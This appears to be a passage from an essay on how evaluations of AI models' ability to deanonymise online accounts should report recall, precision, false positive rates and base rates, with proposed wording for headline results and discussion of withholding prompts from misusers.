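In the abstract of their paper, Lermen and colleagues report "up to 68% recall at 90% precision". They do not name the test there, but the closest result is the 68.3% they measured when matching LinkedIn profiles to a pool of 1,000 Hacker News accounts. A version that is true of this test would be:

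> Every LinkedIn profile in the test had a matching account among 1,000 Hacker News users. For every 100 profiles, the system named the right account for about 68, a wrong one for about 8, and nobody for about 24. The people had publicly linked their two accounts, and the researchers removed the links and names before the test. They did not measure how often the system names somebody when there is no matching account.

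This is much longer than the original, and an abstract has little room. A shorter version could be "68% of targets found in a pool of 1,000 that included them all, with 90% of proposed names correct and false positives not measured".

The words "up to" also need replacing, because a reader who sees only the best of several results cannot tell whether the others were nearly as good or close to zero. The same system's recall at 90% precision was 55% with 89,000 candidates and 8.5% in the test on film comments. The headline should give the result from the test most like the misuse in question, or else both the highest and lowest results.

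The missing false positive rate matters a great deal. For 80% of the names to be right when only one profile in 100 has a matching account, the system could name somebody for no more than about one in 1,000 of the profiles without a match. Whether it can do that is unknown, because every profile in this test had a match.

### Counts, precision tables or likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists would probably want a likelihood ratio on the form, and the European guideline for forensic reports recommends one. The ratio has the advantage of not depending on the base rate, so a court can combine it with other evidence. But for a search, it grows with the size of the pool. In the invented evaluation, recall multiplied by 10,000 candidates and divided by the FPIR gives a ratio of about 20 million. That counts as extremely strong support on the verbal scale used in courts, even though five out of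 six names would be wrong at a base rate of 0.01%.

Readers' mistakes make the problem worse. In the experiments that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, some people gave large ratios far too little weight, while others committed the prosecutor's fallacy. A tester cannot correct for both mistakes by choosing a larger or smaller number.

A precision table shows how many of the names would be right, which is what most readers want to know, but people can quote whichever row suits them. A company selling the system to employers would quote 99.8%, and a developer who wanted to play down the danger would quote 17%.

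Plain counts are harder to misquote, and they let anyone recalculate the other figures. But a reader who does not consider the base rate will take "three false positives in 20,000" to mean that the system is almost always right.

An evaluation should put the table of a million accounts first, because it shows precision as numbers of people, with the raw counts directly below it. It should use likelihood ratios only for questions about one account and one named person, and should describe the other people who might own the account. None of the formats in the experiments was clearly best, so developers should test the table with some journalists and officials before adopting it.

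The tester can also report recall divided by the FPIR, so that readers can apply their own estimate of the base rate. In the example this is 2,000, with a range from about 640 to 6,300. If one account in 10,000 has a match, a reader can divide 2,000 by 10,000 to get about 0.2, or one right name for every five false positives. Unlike the ratio of 20 million, this number doesn't increase just because the pool is larger.

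### Objections to the form

An evaluation should include the precision table even though nobody knows the real base rate and most of the table is therefore guesswork. Leaving it out doesn't avoid the guess, because a closed-world precision assumes a base rate of 100%, which is almost certainly wrong for a large search. Readers can see from the table how much their conclusion depends on the base rate, and often they need only a rough estimate of it. In the invented evaluation, for example, most names are right if more than about one account in 2,000 has a match.

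A tester can sometimes set an upper limit on the base rate too. If a forum has a million accounts and the pool contains 10,000 people with one account each, at most 1% of the accounts can belong to people in the pool. The base rate could be higher for a misuser who first picks out accounts that seem to belong to people in the pool, but then the tester should measure the error rates on accounts picked the same way.

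Cost is a more serious problem. At $2 per search, the 20,000 unmatched queries cost $40,000. To support a precision of 50% at a base rate of 0.01%, the tester would need about 140,000 unmatched queries with no false positives, which would cost $280,000. Supporting a precision of 90% would take about 1.4 million queries and cost about $2.7 million.

One way testers can reduce these costs is to screen queries with a cheap model. In Lermen and colleagues' LinkedIn test, a cheap model first chose a candidate or abstained, and an expensive model checked only the chosen candidates. An unmatched query therefore costs very little when the cheap model abstains. This doesn't distort the result as long as the tester is measuring the whole system and a misuser would use the same two steps.

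Testers can also reuse the matched queries by removing each owner from the pool and searching again. This gives them 2,000 more unmatched queries without finding new people, although these are not independent of the first 2,000 results. The second search also shows directly whether the system abstains on the kind of account it can normally identify.

Unlabelled data can also supply unmatched cases. Shadbeh and colleagues built a dataset of more than 800,000 recordings of Tor traffic, in which the visits by real users were not labelled with the pages visited. They treated these visits as unmatched, which is reasonable when very few real visits are to the pages being sought. Likewise, a tester with a small pool could assume that random accounts from a huge forum belong to people outside it. The assumption will sometimes be wrong. If one in 10,000 of these accounts had an owner in the pool,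 a set of 20,000 would contain two, and a system with 30% recall would find 0.6 of them on average. The tester would wrongly count these as false positives, which is another reason to check each one by hand.

A tester who cannot run more queries can still use the form. The lowest supported base rate they enter will be higher, so readers will know not to apply the result to a search of the whole internet.

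Some details might help misusers, and the most useful would probably be the prompts, the tool settings and the threshold, which they would otherwise have to guess. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, its exact prompts and their code. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the published report that it has seen them. Under the same arrangement, the developer here could publish the error rates and the costs, while the institute checks the threshold, the prompts and a sample of the names.

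Whether to publish detailed calibration results is harder to decide, because they let outsiders check whether the system's confidence is inflated but also help a misuser tell which answers to trust. Publishing one line for the threshold used in the test, as in the example, seems a reasonable compromise. Withholding the FPIR would be much harder to justify, because that figure reveals nothing about how to carry out a search and is the only one that shows the danger to people with no connection to the accounts.

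The last objection is that people will read the caveats as reassurance. A developer could point to the 17% and call the model harmless, even though a harasser who searched a million accounts would expose 30 people and falsely accuse 150. The same system would also be right almost every time for someone who knew that half the accounts belonged to people in the pool.

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would rule a dangerous capability out, and preferably to decide this before the test. For identification, low precision at a low base rate should never be enough. Low recall could be, if the tester switched off the safeguards, used the highest effort, and included people who post a lot. The developer should also put the people exposed and the people falsely accused in the same sentence, so that nobody can quote one without the other. For the invented evaluation, it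 could read:

> The model identified 30% of the account owners who were in a pool of 10,000 people. If somebody used it on a million accounts, of which 100 had an owner in the pool, it would expose about 30 people and falsely accuse about 150 (between 50 and 440). If half the accounts had an owner in the pool, nearly every name would be right.
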